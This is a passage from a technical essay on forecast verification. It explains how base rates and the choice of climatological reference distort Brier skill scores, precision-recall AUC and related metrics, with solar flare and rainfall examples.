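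After a disaster, the public asks who predicted it and rarely checks how often the same people predicted disasters that never came. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, commentators attributed superior ability to the economists who had predicted it. If people judge forecasters only after catastrophes, always predicting one becomes a good strategy. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) call this the forecaster's dilemma.

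Their simulation shows that the problem also affects forecasts of quantities, such as inflation or rainfall. Each outcome was a random number drawn around a mean that changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the mean and stated it. Another, the "extremist", always stated the mean plus 2.5. Over 10,000 cases, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. For the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist appeared better.

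Very large outcomes tend to be those that exceeded their mean by an unusual amount. If we select cases because their outcomes were very large, even honest forecasts made in advance will be too low on average. A calibration check avoids this bias because it selects cases by their forecasts, which keeps any false alarms in the group.

For forecasts that give a full probability distribution, Lerch and colleagues discuss weighted proper scores, which emphasize extreme values while still counting every case. The bounded Brier score works similarly for yes-or-no events. An evaluator worried about missed events can restrict it to low cost ratios, where each miss counts heavily, and still penalize false alarms.

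## What happens to each score when the base rate changes and discrimination does not?

Researchers may test a forecasting method on one data set where the event happens in one case in ten and another where it happens in one in a thousand. Even if the method separates events from non-events equally well in both, its Brier skill score (BSS) and average precision (AP) will be much lower in the second. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know how much difference the base rate alone can make.

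### Precision at different base rates

Recall is a share of the events and the false positive rate is a share of the non-events, so neither changes if a sample simply contains more events of the same kind. Precision depends on both groups. True positives make up π times the recall of all cases, and false positives make up 1 − π times the false positive rate. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, combines these into a formula equivalent to

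precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR(1 − π)/π)

where TPR is the recall and FPR the false positive rate. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the formula gives the following results.

| Base rate | True positives per 100,000 cases | False positives per 100,000 cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

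Once events are fairly rare, making them ten times rarer removes nine-tenths of the true positives and leaves the false positives almost unchanged.

The formula applies at every threshold, so it can predict a whole precision-recall curve. Williams tested this with a simple simulated problem. He used the curve for 5,000 events and 5,000 non-events to predict the curve for 500 events and 5,000 non-events, and the prediction agreed well with the measured curve. The area under the curve falls as the base rate falls. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), AP is 0.918 in a group of patients with a base rate of 50% and 0.463 in one with a base rate of 5%, although discrimination is the same.

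This reasoning assumes that the events and non-events in the new sample resemble those in the old one. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, compare this situation to a medical test that detects the same share of sick patients however many people catch the disease. The assumption can fail when something else changes along with the base rate. Rain in winter may have different causes from rain in summer, so a forecaster's recall and false positive rate may differ between the seasons.

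### A and B at three base rates

Suppose forecasts A and B keep their ROC curves while the base rate changes. At every base rate, A's top group contains 40% of the events and 0.1% of the non-events, and B's contains 96% of the events and 1.5% of the non-events. If the forecasters also recalibrate their probabilities to each new base rate, the forecasts get these scores.

| Base rate | BSS of A | BSS of B | AP of A | AP of B |
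|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.630 | 0.828 | 0.742 | 0.849 |
| 1% | 0.364 | 0.378 | 0.403 | 0.384 |
| 0.1% | 0.118 | 0.059 | 0.123 | 0.060 |

Both measures prefer B at 10% and A at 0.1%. They disagree only at 1%, the base rate in the original example.

A's scores at 0.1% are easiest to calculate for a million cases, of which 1,000 are events.

| Group | Events | Non-events | Recalibrated probability | Precision if the user flags down to this group |
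|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 400 | 1,009 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Middle | 500 | 45,409 | 1.09% | 1.90% |
| Bottom | 100 | 952,582 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The average probability given to events is 0.4 × 0.284 + 0.5 × 0.0109 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.119. Subtracting the base rate and dividing by 1 − π gives a BSS of (0.119 − 0.001) / 0.999 = 0.118. AP uses the precisions in the last column instead, so it is 0.4 × 0.284 + 0.5 × 0.019 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.123.

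B loses its lead because its top group contains about fourteen times as many non-events as A's. At a base rate of 10% this hardly matters, since 88% of the cases in B's top group are still events. At 0.1%, the group contains 960 events and 14,531 non-events, so B's forecast probabilities can never exceed 6.2%.

The base rate also affects which users each forecast suits. At a base rate of 10%, A is the better forecast only for users with a cost ratio above 82%. That boundary falls to 29.5% at a base rate of 1% and to 4% at 0.1%. The Brier score weights all cost ratios equally, so A's score becomes better than B's as the boundary falls. A overtakes B on BSS when the base rate falls below 0.89% and on AP when it falls below 1.2%, so the two measures rank the forecasts differently only between those rates.

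In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show the same kind of reversal with two classifiers that swap ranks by PR-AUC between base rates of 10% and 0.1%. They warn that researchers could exploit this by choosing a base rate at which their own method ranks first. A reversal is possible only if the ROC curves cross, because Davis and Goadrich's theorem applies at every base rate.

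The BSS figures in the table depend on the forecaster recalibrating to the new base rate. To adjust a probability, the forecaster multiplies its odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, this factor is 0.099, which turns A's 80% into 28%. If A's forecaster kept saying 80%, 10% and about 0.1% after this fall, the BSS would be −0.62 instead of 0.118. AP would be the same with or without recalibration.

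As the base rate approaches zero, both scores approach zero for any forecast that has at least some false positives at every threshold. At a base rate of 0.01%, A's BSS is 0.016 and B's is 0.006. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, point out that the unadjusted Brier score of any calibrated forecast also shrinks to zero, which looks like an improvement. A's Brier score falls from 0.033 at a base rate of 10% to 0.0009 at 0.1%.

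### Can a correction remove the effect?

Whether to remove the base rate's effect on PR-AUC depends on what the score is for. People who have to respond to warnings are worse off when events are rarer, because a larger share of the warnings is false, and a lower PR-AUC reflects that. But comparing how well methods discriminate, or checking whether one has got worse over time, requires a score that the base rate does not affect. In *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) note that the share of fraudulent payments can change tenfold from one day to the next, so a drop in a fraud detection model's PR-AUC may have nothing to do with the model.

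Researchers have proposed several corrections. The table shows five of them applied to A and B, each of which has the same discrimination in every column by construction. A correction that fully removed the effect of the base rate would give A the same value in all three columns, and would do the same for B.

| Correction | A at 10% | A at 1% | A at 0.1% | B at 10% | B at 1% | B at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
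| Chance-adjusted PR-AUC | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Lift | 7.4 | 40 | 123 | 8.5 | 38 | 60 |
| Boyd's normalized area | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Area under the precision-recall-gain curve | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| AP restated at a base rate of 1% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

An uninformative forecast scores 0 on chance-adjusted PR-AUC and 1 on lift (PR-AUC / π, where π is the base rate). But neither correction shows how far above chance a forecast with a given ROC curve should score.

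As the base rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, A's chance-adjusted PR-AUC drops from 0.71 to 0.12 and its lift rises from 7 to 123. If one study reported A's results at 10% and another at 0.1%, a reader using the chance-adjusted score would wrongly conclude that the first study had the much better forecast, while a reader using lift would wrongly favor the second. Lift would remove the effect of the base rate if AP were proportional to it, but A's AP falls only sixfold when the base rate falls a hundredfold. AP becomes nearly proportional to the base rate for extremely rare events, where A's lift levels off at about 168 and B's at about 63.

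Lift also cannot exceed 1/π, so it cannot be high for common events. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, used lift to assess predictions of complications over two years. Lift was 6.1 for a group of bone marrow disorders and only 2.1 for the spread of the cancer, although the model discriminated no better for the bone marrow disorders (the ROC areas were 0.71 and 0.73). The lift of 6.1 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 15.1. For cardiovascular disease, which had a base rate of 30%, the model's lift was 1.6, and even a perfect forecast would have had a lift of only 3.3. Lift was highest for the rarest diagnoses, as one would expect even if the model discriminated equally well for all of them.

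**Boyd's normalized area.** Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, start from the worst possible ranking, in which every non-event comes before every event. Even then, precision at recall r is πr / (1 − π + πr), because there are only so many non-events to flag. No forecast can have a curve below this one, and the area under it is

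minimum PR-AUC = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

The minimum possible PR-AUC is 0.31 at a base rate of 50%, 0.05 at 10% and 0.005 at 1%. Boyd and his co-authors subtract this minimum from PR-AUC and divide by one minus the minimum, so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1.

Their correction matters most when base rates are not low. Researchers often average PR-AUC over several tasks. In one film database that Boyd and his co-authors discuss, the base rate is near 50% for predicting a person's gender and near 5% for predicting a genre. The gender task enters the average with a PR-AUC of at least 0.31, however badly the model ranks the cases. A developer who discards non-events until the base rate rises from 1% to 50% also raises the minimum PR-AUC by 0.3.

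Boyd and his co-authors object to chance adjustment because its lowest possible score depends on the base rate and because scores can be negative. The first objection has some merit for common events, since the lowest score is −0.39 at a base rate of 50%. At 1%, the lowest score is only −0.005, and the two corrections give A almost the same score. A negative score also seems reasonable for a ranking worse than chance, and BSS can be negative too. A's fall from 0.73 to 0.12 shows that an equal range does not make scores fully comparable, and Boyd and his co-authors do not claim that it does.

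**Precision-recall gain.** Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, rescale both axes of the curve:

- Precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)
- Recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

Each gain is 0 when the original precision or recall equals the base rate and 1 when it is perfect. Points on the new axes can be joined with straight lines, which removes the interpolation error described earlier. Flach and Kull also show that the area under the new curve is related to the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and that choosing a model by ordinary PR-AUC can favor one with a lower expected F1.

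Williams shows that precision gain equals 1 − FPR/TPR, so the base rate cancels out. Recall gain still depends on the base rate π, because it equals 1 − [π / (1 − π)] × (1 − recall) / recall. For rare events, this formula stretches the low-recall end of the curve. At a base rate of 1%, recalls from 1% to about 2% take up half of the recall-gain axis. In a sample with 100 events, half the area would therefore depend on where the forecast places its two highest-ranked events.

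Precision gain also stops being useful at very low base rates, because almost any informative forecast scores close to 1. Siblini and his co-authors found this with fraud data at a base rate of 0.3%. At 0.1%, 94% of the cases in B's top group are false alarms, yet its precision gain is 0.985. The resulting areas hardly change with the base rate, but they are also nearly the same for A and B. A's area is larger even at 10%, where B has a much higher BSS and AP.

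Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, explain that the area is not well defined if the first group of cases a user flags already has a higher recall than the base rate. The area starts at a recall equal to the base rate, but precision is undefined until the user flags at least one group. The problem is common with small samples and rare events. A's first point has a recall of 40%, so the values in the table also assume that a user could flag a random part of the top group. Sutariya and Petersen offer a partial area that begins at a higher recall gain. For A at a base rate of 1%, it would have to begin at a recall gain of 0.985, which would leave out nearly the whole axis.

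**A fixed base rate.** Siblini and his co-authors choose a reference base rate π₀ and calculate the precision the forecast would have had at that rate:

restated precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

Restating A's top group from a base rate of 1% to 0.1% gives a weight of 10.1. The precision becomes 40 / (40 + 10.1 × 10), or 28%, which matches the calculation for a million cases. Restating BSS requires adjusting the probabilities as well as the weights.

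Siblini and his co-authors ran simulations with a million cases each. As they lowered the base rate from 50% to 0.1%, ordinary PR-AUC fell, while the restated version barely changed. When they made the cases harder to tell apart and let the base rate vary at random, the restated version declined smoothly and the ordinary one fluctuated. The restated version is the only correction in the table that fully removes the effect of the base rate from AP.

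Restating still requires a choice of π₀, which can change whether A or B scores higher. B scores higher than A at 10% (0.849 to 0.742) but lower at 0.1% (0.060 to 0.123). Siblini and his co-authors compared how different measures rank 30 models on each of several hundred data sets. On the four data sets with base rates below 1%, restating at 50% produced rankings closer to those of the ROC area than to those of the original PR-AUC. They advise keeping π₀ near the real base rate if the aim is to preserve what the original measure rewards. For a comparison between studies, the natural choice is the base rate the eventual user will face.

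Restating scores at a much lower base rate also magnifies sampling error. A's top group has only 10 false positives, so its false positive rate has a standard error of about 32%. If that rate were one standard error higher or lower, precision would be 75% or 85% at a base rate of 1%, but 23% or 37% at 0.1%. Brabec and his co-authors prove that the resulting uncertainty in precision never exceeds the larger of the relative errors in recall and the false positive rate. They therefore advise building a test set that measures those two rates well, even if its base rate is unrealistic, and then calculating precision with the formula; discarding cases to match the real base rate only adds noise.

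### Larger solar flares have lower skill scores

In real studies, a change in base rate often comes with a change in the event being forecast. Astronomers classify solar flares by their peak X-ray brightness, and each class is ten times as bright as the one before. C flares are common, M flares are less common, and X flares are rare. Studies usually report lower skill for the brighter classes.

In *A Statistical Solar Flare Forecast Method*, Wheatland forecast flares for each day from 1976 to 2003 using only the record of earlier flares. His forecasts had a BSS of 0.272 for M flares, which occurred on 25.4% of days, and 0.066 for X flares, which occurred on 3.6%. He also calculated the BSS of the official US forecasts for 1987 to 2003, which was 0.262 for M flares and −0.006 for X flares.

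The official forecasters' low score for X flares came partly from poor calibration. Their average forecast was 6.4%, but X flares occurred on only 3.5% of days, and they did especially badly in two of the years. Their average forecast was 24.4% on days with an X flare and 5.7% on other days. Wheatland's method had a much smaller gap, with averages of 12.2% and 3.7%, but its BSS over the same years was higher, at 0.078.

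In *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods, I* (2016), Barnes, Leka and colleagues tested eleven methods on the same 12,965 observations of active regions on the Sun. The table gives the BSS of one of the best methods, which was well calibrated, and of two machine-learning methods.

| Event | Base rate | Magnetic-field statistics | ASAP | SMART2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C flare or larger within 24 hours | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
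| M flare or larger within 12 hours | 3.1% | 0.13 | −0.01 | −4.31 |
| Upper M flare or larger within 12 hours | 0.7% | 0.06 | −0.84 | −11.2 |

Barnes and his co-authors attribute the very negative scores to how the machine-learning methods were tuned. Developers had generally tuned them to do well as yes-or-no forecasts with a threshold of 50%. The best threshold for a rare event is usually much lower, so this tuning led the methods to overstate the probabilities. BSS penalizes this heavily, and more so as the base rate falls.

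The well-calibrated method also declined, which is harder to explain. Barnes and his co-authors suggest that there were fewer large flares to learn from, and that a lower base rate leads to lower forecast probabilities. The forecast period also changed from 24 to 12 hours between the first two rows. The events therefore differ in size, period, rarity and the amount of training data, and the BSS alone can't separate the effects of these differences.

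A rough calculation shows how much of the decline rarity alone could explain. It assumes that the method's scores for events and non-events follow two bell curves of equal width, that the distance between the curves stays the same, and that the probabilities are calibrated. A forecast with a BSS of 0.32 at a base rate of 20.1% would then have a BSS of about 0.13 at 3.1% and 0.04 at 0.7%. The reported values were 0.13 and 0.06, and Barnes and his co-authors put the standard errors for a similar analysis at about 0.02 and 0.03, so rarity could account for the whole decline. Under the same assumptions, the BSS of Wheatland's method would fall from 0.272 at 25.4% to about 0.10 at 3.6%. He found 0.066, so rarity could account for most of that decline too. Real scores need not follow bell curves, but these results give little reason to think that large flares are much harder to tell apart from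 quiet periods than smaller ones are.

The rarer solar flares even appear more predictable by one simple test, which is how much a flare the day before raises the odds of another. Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, counted M flares on 2,021 of 9,828 days and X flares on 254, which gives base rates of 20.6% and 2.6%. The chance of another flare of the same class the next day was just over 50% for M flares and about 20% for X flares. Relative to these base rates, a flare the day before raised the odds about fourfold for M flares and ninefold for X flares. The official forecasts of both classes still failed to beat simple baselines.

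A higher base rate does not guarantee a higher score either. Barnes and his co-authors also scored the methods on a small subset of the data, limited mainly to regions that had already produced at least ten flares. The base rate for M flares or larger rose from 3.1% to 24.1%, but the BSS of the magnetic-field method fell from 0.13 to 0.08. Nearly all the regions in this subset were active, so it lacked the easy cases, and the method had been trained on a different mix of regions.

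### Scores that do not vanish for rare events

Weather forecasters have the same problem when they raise the amount of rain that counts as an event. Stephenson and his co-authors studied 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. The forecasts remained far better than chance as the threshold rose. Recall fell, but much more slowly than it would have for random warnings. Most of the usual scores for yes-or-no forecasts still shrank toward zero, which could wrongly suggest that nobody can forecast extreme rain.

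Their extreme dependency score (EDS) measures how quickly recall falls:

EDS = 2 ln π / ln(π × recall) − 1

The score assumes that the forecaster flags as many cases as there are events. Random warnings then have a recall equal to the base rate, π, and score 0, while perfect ones score 1. At Eskdalemuir, the score settled near 0.65 for the weather service's forecasts and 0.35 for forecasts that repeated the previous six hours. At these values, each time the event became ten times rarer, recall fell by a factor of about 1.6 for the weather service's forecasts and 3 for the repeated ones. It would fall by a factor of 10 for random warnings.

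A score can avoid vanishing and still depend on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson give an example in which recall stays at 55% and the false positive rate at 5%, while the base rate rises from 10% to 30%. EDS falls from 0.59 to 0.34. It also ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who always said yes would score a perfect 1. They therefore replaced the base rate in the formula with the false positive rate, F, to get the extremal dependence index:

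EDI = (ln F − ln recall) / (ln F + ln recall)

This is 0.67 at both base rates. They also proposed a symmetric version, which treats events and non-events alike.

EDI is independent of the base rate only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. If a higher rainfall threshold changes the kind of storm that counts as an event, EDI can change because the forecasting problem has changed. The indices also apply only to yes-or-no forecasts at one threshold.

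## Which climatology should be the reference when base rates vary by place or time?

Base rates also differ within a single study. Heavy rain is more common on some coasts than in a desert, and solar flares are more common in some years than in others. If researchers pool cases from many places and dates, a forecaster can get a good score just by knowing where and when events are common, without being able to tell one day from another in any one place. Whether this knowledge alone earns a positive Brier skill score (BSS) depends on which climatology the researchers use as the reference.

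### Three references for the same forecasts

The simplest reference is the base rate of the test sample, π. It is the best constant forecast for those cases, but no forecaster knows it in advance. A long-run rate from earlier data can be known in advance but may be out of date. A local or seasonal rate uses more information by giving each case the usual frequency for its place or time of year.

The Brier score of each reference is:

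- Sample base rate: π(1 − π)
- Long-run rate r: π(1 − π) + (r − π)²
- Local rates: π(1 − π) − V

Here V is the variance of the local base rates over all cases, and the last formula assumes that the local rates match the frequencies in the sample. A long-run rate that differs from π makes the reference worse and so raises the BSS of a given forecast, while local rates make the reference better and lower the BSS.

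Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases in the example of forecasts A and B come from places where the event happens 10% of the time, and the other 9,000 come from places where it never happens. The overall base rate is still 1%, and V is 0.0009. Suppose also that the long-run rate in earlier data was 3%.

| Reference | Its Brier score | BSS of A | BSS of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample base rate, 1% | 0.0099 | 0.364 | 0.378 |
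| Long-run rate, 3% | 0.0103 | 0.388 | 0.402 |
| Local rates, 10% or 0% | 0.0090 | 0.300 | 0.316 |

B has the higher BSS in every row, but A's BSS ranges from 0.30 to 0.39 even though its probabilities and the outcomes don't change. A reader who compares published scores therefore needs to know which reference each study used. MET, a software package for checking weather forecasts, calculates two versions. According to *About the BSS of ensemble forecast*, a help-desk reply from UCAR, a US atmospheric research consortium, the output labelled "BSS" uses an external climatology and "BSS_SMPL" uses the sample's own.

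*GenCast* uses the same sample base rate as the reference for all locations. For an event such as being close to a cyclone, a forecast can beat that reference just by giving low probabilities in regions that rarely have cyclones.

### Credit for knowing where events happen

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show how large this effect can be. They imagine two islands where forecasters know only each island's usual temperature distribution. Each day's maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of α on one island and −α on the other. The event is a maximum temperature above zero. Each day's forecast probability is the share of 100 further random draws from the same island's distribution that are above zero, so it contains no information specific to that day. They simulated 40,000 days on each island for each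 value of α.

When Hamill and Juras pooled the islands, the BSS rose as α increased, although one would expect zero skill at any α from forecasts that can't distinguish one day from another. The BSS rose because the pooled base rate stays at 50%, while the forecasts stay close to each island's own rate. With α = 1, the event happens on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, which implies a pooled BSS of about 0.46. With α = 2, the rates are 98% and 2%, and the BSS is about 0.91. The skill score based on the ROC area also rose.

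Pooling also hides differences in skill. With α = 2, worthless forecasts score 0.91, so a perfect forecaster can score only 0.09 higher. Hamill had encountered a similar problem in his own work, when a ROC curve for five-day wind speed forecasts looked far better than experience suggested it should.

Using a pooled climatology as the reference inflates the BSS less when events are rare. A forecaster who always forecasts the local rate gets a pooled BSS of V / [π(1 − π)]. In the example with local rates of 10% and 0%, that is 0.0009 / 0.0099, or 0.09. If events were ten times rarer everywhere, with local rates of 1% and 0%, the BSS would be only 0.009.

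PR-AUC has no reference forecast to adjust, and evaluators usually compare it with the overall base rate. The forecaster who states the local rates puts all 100 events in a group of 1,000 cases, so precision is 10% at a recall of 100%, and PR-AUC is 0.10, ten times the overall base rate. The ROC area is 0.95. If events were ten times rarer, PR-AUC would be 0.01, but the ratio to the base rate and the ROC area would stay the same. Lift and the ROC area can therefore be high even when the forecaster has no skill in timing and the BSS is close to zero.

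These pooled scores don't show whether the forecaster knew where events would happen or when. Someone who could identify the tenth of days on which all the events happen, but had no idea where, would get exactly the same scores. To separate the two kinds of knowledge, an evaluator can score the risky places alone. Suppose all 550 cases in A's top two groups are in those places. A's average precision there is 0.412, almost the same as its 0.403 over all cases, but an uninformative forecast now scores 0.10 instead of 0.01, so A's lift falls from 40 to 4.

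Knowing which places are dangerous can still be useful. An aid agency deciding where to open its first office may not know the local rates, so the pooled base rate is a fair reference for it. But someone who already lives in one of the risky places learns nothing from a constant daily forecast of 10%.

### Places with more variable outcomes dominate the total

In their second experiment, Hamill and Juras made the forecasts worthless on one island and good on the other. The event was now a temperature above 2. On island 1, temperatures had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the forecasts were again unrelated to the outcomes. On island 2, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.9, and they increased the standard deviation, β, from 1 to 3. Increasing β makes temperatures above 2 more common on island 2 but doesn't change the correlation.

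The clearest figures are for the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts. It divides the number of correct warnings by the number of cases that had a warning, an event or both, after subtracting the number of correct warnings expected by chance from both numbers.

| | Island 1 | Island 2 | Average of the two | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | −0.002 | 0.420 | 0.209 | 0.193 |
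| β = 3 | −0.002 | 0.533 | 0.265 | 0.499 |

With β = 1, the event happens on 2% to 3% of days on both islands, and the pooled score is close to their average. With β = 3, it happens on 26% of days on island 2. That island then accounts for more than 98% of the correct warnings, and the pooled score nearly matches its score. The pooled BSS also moves toward island 2's score as β rises. If forecasts were good only on the island where events are rare, pooling would understate the average skill.

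Real rainfall forecasts behave similarly. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States. The pooled equitable threat score was about 0.415, although most locations scored well below that. When they divided the locations into six classes by how often such rain falls and averaged the class scores, they got about 0.28.

McDermott and colleagues prove a related result for PR-AUC. Their third theorem considers two groups of cases and a forecast that is perfectly calibrated in the group with the lower base rate. As that base rate approaches zero, the swap of neighboring cases that raises PR-AUC most is almost certain to involve two cases from the other group. A calibrated forecast must give low probabilities to nearly all cases in a group with so few events, so those cases rank low, where swaps usually add little to PR-AUC.

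McDermott and colleagues explored how this could affect model development by simulating groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly improving the forecasts according to one measure. In one version, they made whichever single swap raised the measure most. In another, they randomly moved scores by up to three places in the ranking and kept the best of 15 attempts. Choosing by PR-AUC favored the 5% group in both versions, and the 1% group's ROC area fell in the random version. Choosing by the overall ROC area improved both groups together. But the random version had only 100 cases per group, so the 1% group would have had about one event.

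The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public data sets and compared groups defined by sex and by race. Where the groups had similar base rates, the results were mixed. The larger the difference in base rates, the more PR-AUC favored the group with more events (rank correlation 0.905). That correlation comes from only eight comparisons, in which the base rates differed by much less than the factor of five in the simulation. The theorem also requires perfect calibration in one group, which McDermott and colleagues list as a major limitation.

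Tuning an armed-conflict forecasting model on pooled PR-AUC is likely to improve mainly its ranking of cases in countries that already have frequent conflict. That may suit an organization with few staff that wants to reach as many conflicts as possible, but it would be a poor way to develop warnings of war in peaceful countries.

### Remedies and their limits

Hamill and Juras propose several ways to calculate the BSS when base rates vary. The simplest computes a single overall BSS but uses each case's local base rate as the reference. This gives the expected zero in the first island experiment, but it fails in the second. The overall BSS is then an average of the local skill scores, weighted by each place's number of cases times πₖ(1 − πₖ), where πₖ is the local base rate. With β = 3, island 2 would still get 89% of the weight. For equal numbers of cases, a place with a 10% base rate gets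 about nine times as much weight as one with a 1% base rate.

To give every case equal weight, they calculate a separate BSS for each place and average the scores, weighting each by its place's number of cases. This works in both experiments. They recommend the same kind of average for the ROC area and the equitable threat score.

Giving every place equal weight is not always better, however. The Brier score measures the average regret of a range of users, and most of the regret that a good forecast can prevent is in places where events are fairly common. An agency responsible for the whole area can reasonably give those places more weight. The average of separate scores measures how well the forecasts do in a typical place.

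Averaging local BSS values also works badly when events are rare. If each place has 100 cases and a base rate of 1%, about 37% of places will have no events, and their BSS will be undefined when the reference is the base rate of those same cases. A local BSS can't be higher than 1 but has no lower limit, so a few false alarms in places with very few events can pull the average far down. Hamill and Juras warn that such averages may not be resistant to outliers.

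They also caution that a small sample gives a poor estimate of the local base rate, and that estimating it from the test cases makes forecasts look worse than they are. With n independent test cases in a place, the reference's Brier score is on average 1 − 1/n times what it would be with the true base rate. If every place has 20 cases, a forecaster who states the true local rates would get an overall BSS of about −0.05. If the rates are instead estimated from 20 earlier cases per place, their random errors raise the reference's Brier score, and the same forecaster would get about 0.05. With a true base rate of 1%, 82% of places would have no events in their 20 earlier cases, so the reference would give events there a probability of zero.

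In the rainfall example, Hamill and Juras grouped places with similar base rates instead of scoring each one alone, which suggests a compromise. For rare events, grouping places into a few large classes based on earlier data is likely to be safer than scoring hundreds of places separately. Some statistical tests can check whether tables of results can be validly pooled, but they assume independent cases, and forecasts for neighboring places often share the same errors.

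Another remedy is to redefine the event so that it has the same base rate everywhere. On the islands, the event could be a temperature above the local median instead of above zero. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022) takes this approach for weather forecasts several weeks ahead. It counts a value as above normal if it would have been in the top third at that location for the same day and month in 1981–2010, so the reference probability is one-third everywhere.

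Replacing a fixed threshold with a local one, such as the local median, changes which event is being forecast, as Hamill and Juras acknowledge. A farmer whose crop dies at 0°C needs to know the chance of frost, however common frost is locally. This approach also works only for events defined by a threshold on a quantity such as temperature or rainfall, so it can't be used for the outbreak of a war.

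Hamill and Juras advise researchers, whichever method they choose, to score a climatological forecast first and confirm that it gets zero, as expected. Researchers can run the same check for PR-AUC by scoring a forecast that consists only of the local rates. The result shows how much of a pooled PR-AUC someone could get without any skill at predicting when events will happen.

### When base rates change over time

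A long record makes the estimate of a base rate more precise but may include years that no longer resemble the present. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, examined official US forecasts of whether temperature and rainfall in coming months and seasons would be below, near or above normal. The forecasters defined these categories so that each had occurred a third of the time in 1961–90. But 1995–98 was warmer and wetter, and the average forecast probabilities stayed near one-third. The skill score Wilks used, which extends the BSS to several ordered categories, was very low. Yet the temperature forecasts, and the rainfall forecasts up to a few months ahead, had substantial resolution, because outcomes were more frequent when the forecasters gave them higher probabilities.

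An outdated reference makes these forecasts look good only if the forecasters notice the change. If their average probability equals the old base rate, the Brier scores of the forecasts and the reference both include the same penalty, (r − π)², which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Forecasters who had recognized the warmer climate would have gained an advantage over the reference.

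The rate of solar flares changes faster. Leka, Park and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II*, tested operational forecasts from several countries for 2016 and 2017. Flares of class M or larger occurred on 26 of the 731 days, or 3.6%. The ordinary BSS used that rate as its reference, but no forecaster could have known it in advance. Leka and colleagues therefore calculated a second skill score, using the share of the previous 120 days that had a flare as each day's reference. They argue that an operational forecast should have to beat the best forecast available without any skill.

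A 120-day window is short enough to follow the rise and fall of solar activity, while a 360-day window lags at the beginning and end of a solar cycle. If days are independent and the flare rate is constant, estimating the rate from 120 days raises the reference's expected Brier score by only 1/120, or 0.8%. The 120-day rate can also contain information about coming flares. Leka and colleagues think sudden changes in it, such as one around September 2017, probably reflect active regions that reappeared as the Sun rotated.

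The two references gave similar results, which is reassuring for these two years. However, Leka and colleagues put the uncertainty of the skill scores for M flares at roughly 0.10, so the test could not have reliably detected small differences between forecasting methods. They also included the 120-day reference in the comparison as if it were another method, the kind of check that Hamill and Juras recommend.

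The choice matters more when a forecasting method depends on data from an earlier solar cycle. In *Flare Forecasting Using the Evolution of McIntosh Sunspot Classifications*, McCloskey, Gallagher and Bloomfield (2018) calculated how often different types of sunspot group produced flares in 1988–96 and used those rates to forecast flares in 1996–2008. One method used a group's current type, and the other used how its type had changed over the previous day. Both methods forecast too many flares, because groups of the same type produced on average about 80% as many flares of class C or larger in the later cycle, and about 50% as many of class M or larger.

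McCloskey and colleagues then multiplied the old flare rates by whatever factor gave the best BSS in the later cycle.

| Flares forecast | Method | BSS with old rates | Best factor | BSS after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or larger | Current type | −0.09 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| C or larger | Change in type | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| M or larger | Current type | −0.36 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| M or larger | Change in type | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

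The correction improved reliability but left resolution unchanged. It used the later cycle's outcomes, as McCloskey and colleagues point out, so the last column shows what a forecaster could have achieved by predicting the right factor in advance.

The weaker cycle can't explain the whole problem. If it did, the best factors would be about 0.8 and 0.5, but all four are much lower. The reference was the later cycle's base rate, which gave it a fairly small advantage over methods that used only the earlier cycle. For M flares, that base rate was about 4%. Even an outdated constant forecast of 8%, twice that rate, would have had a Brier score of 0.040, better than the 0.052 and 0.043 of the two uncorrected methods.

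### Is climatology a fair reference?

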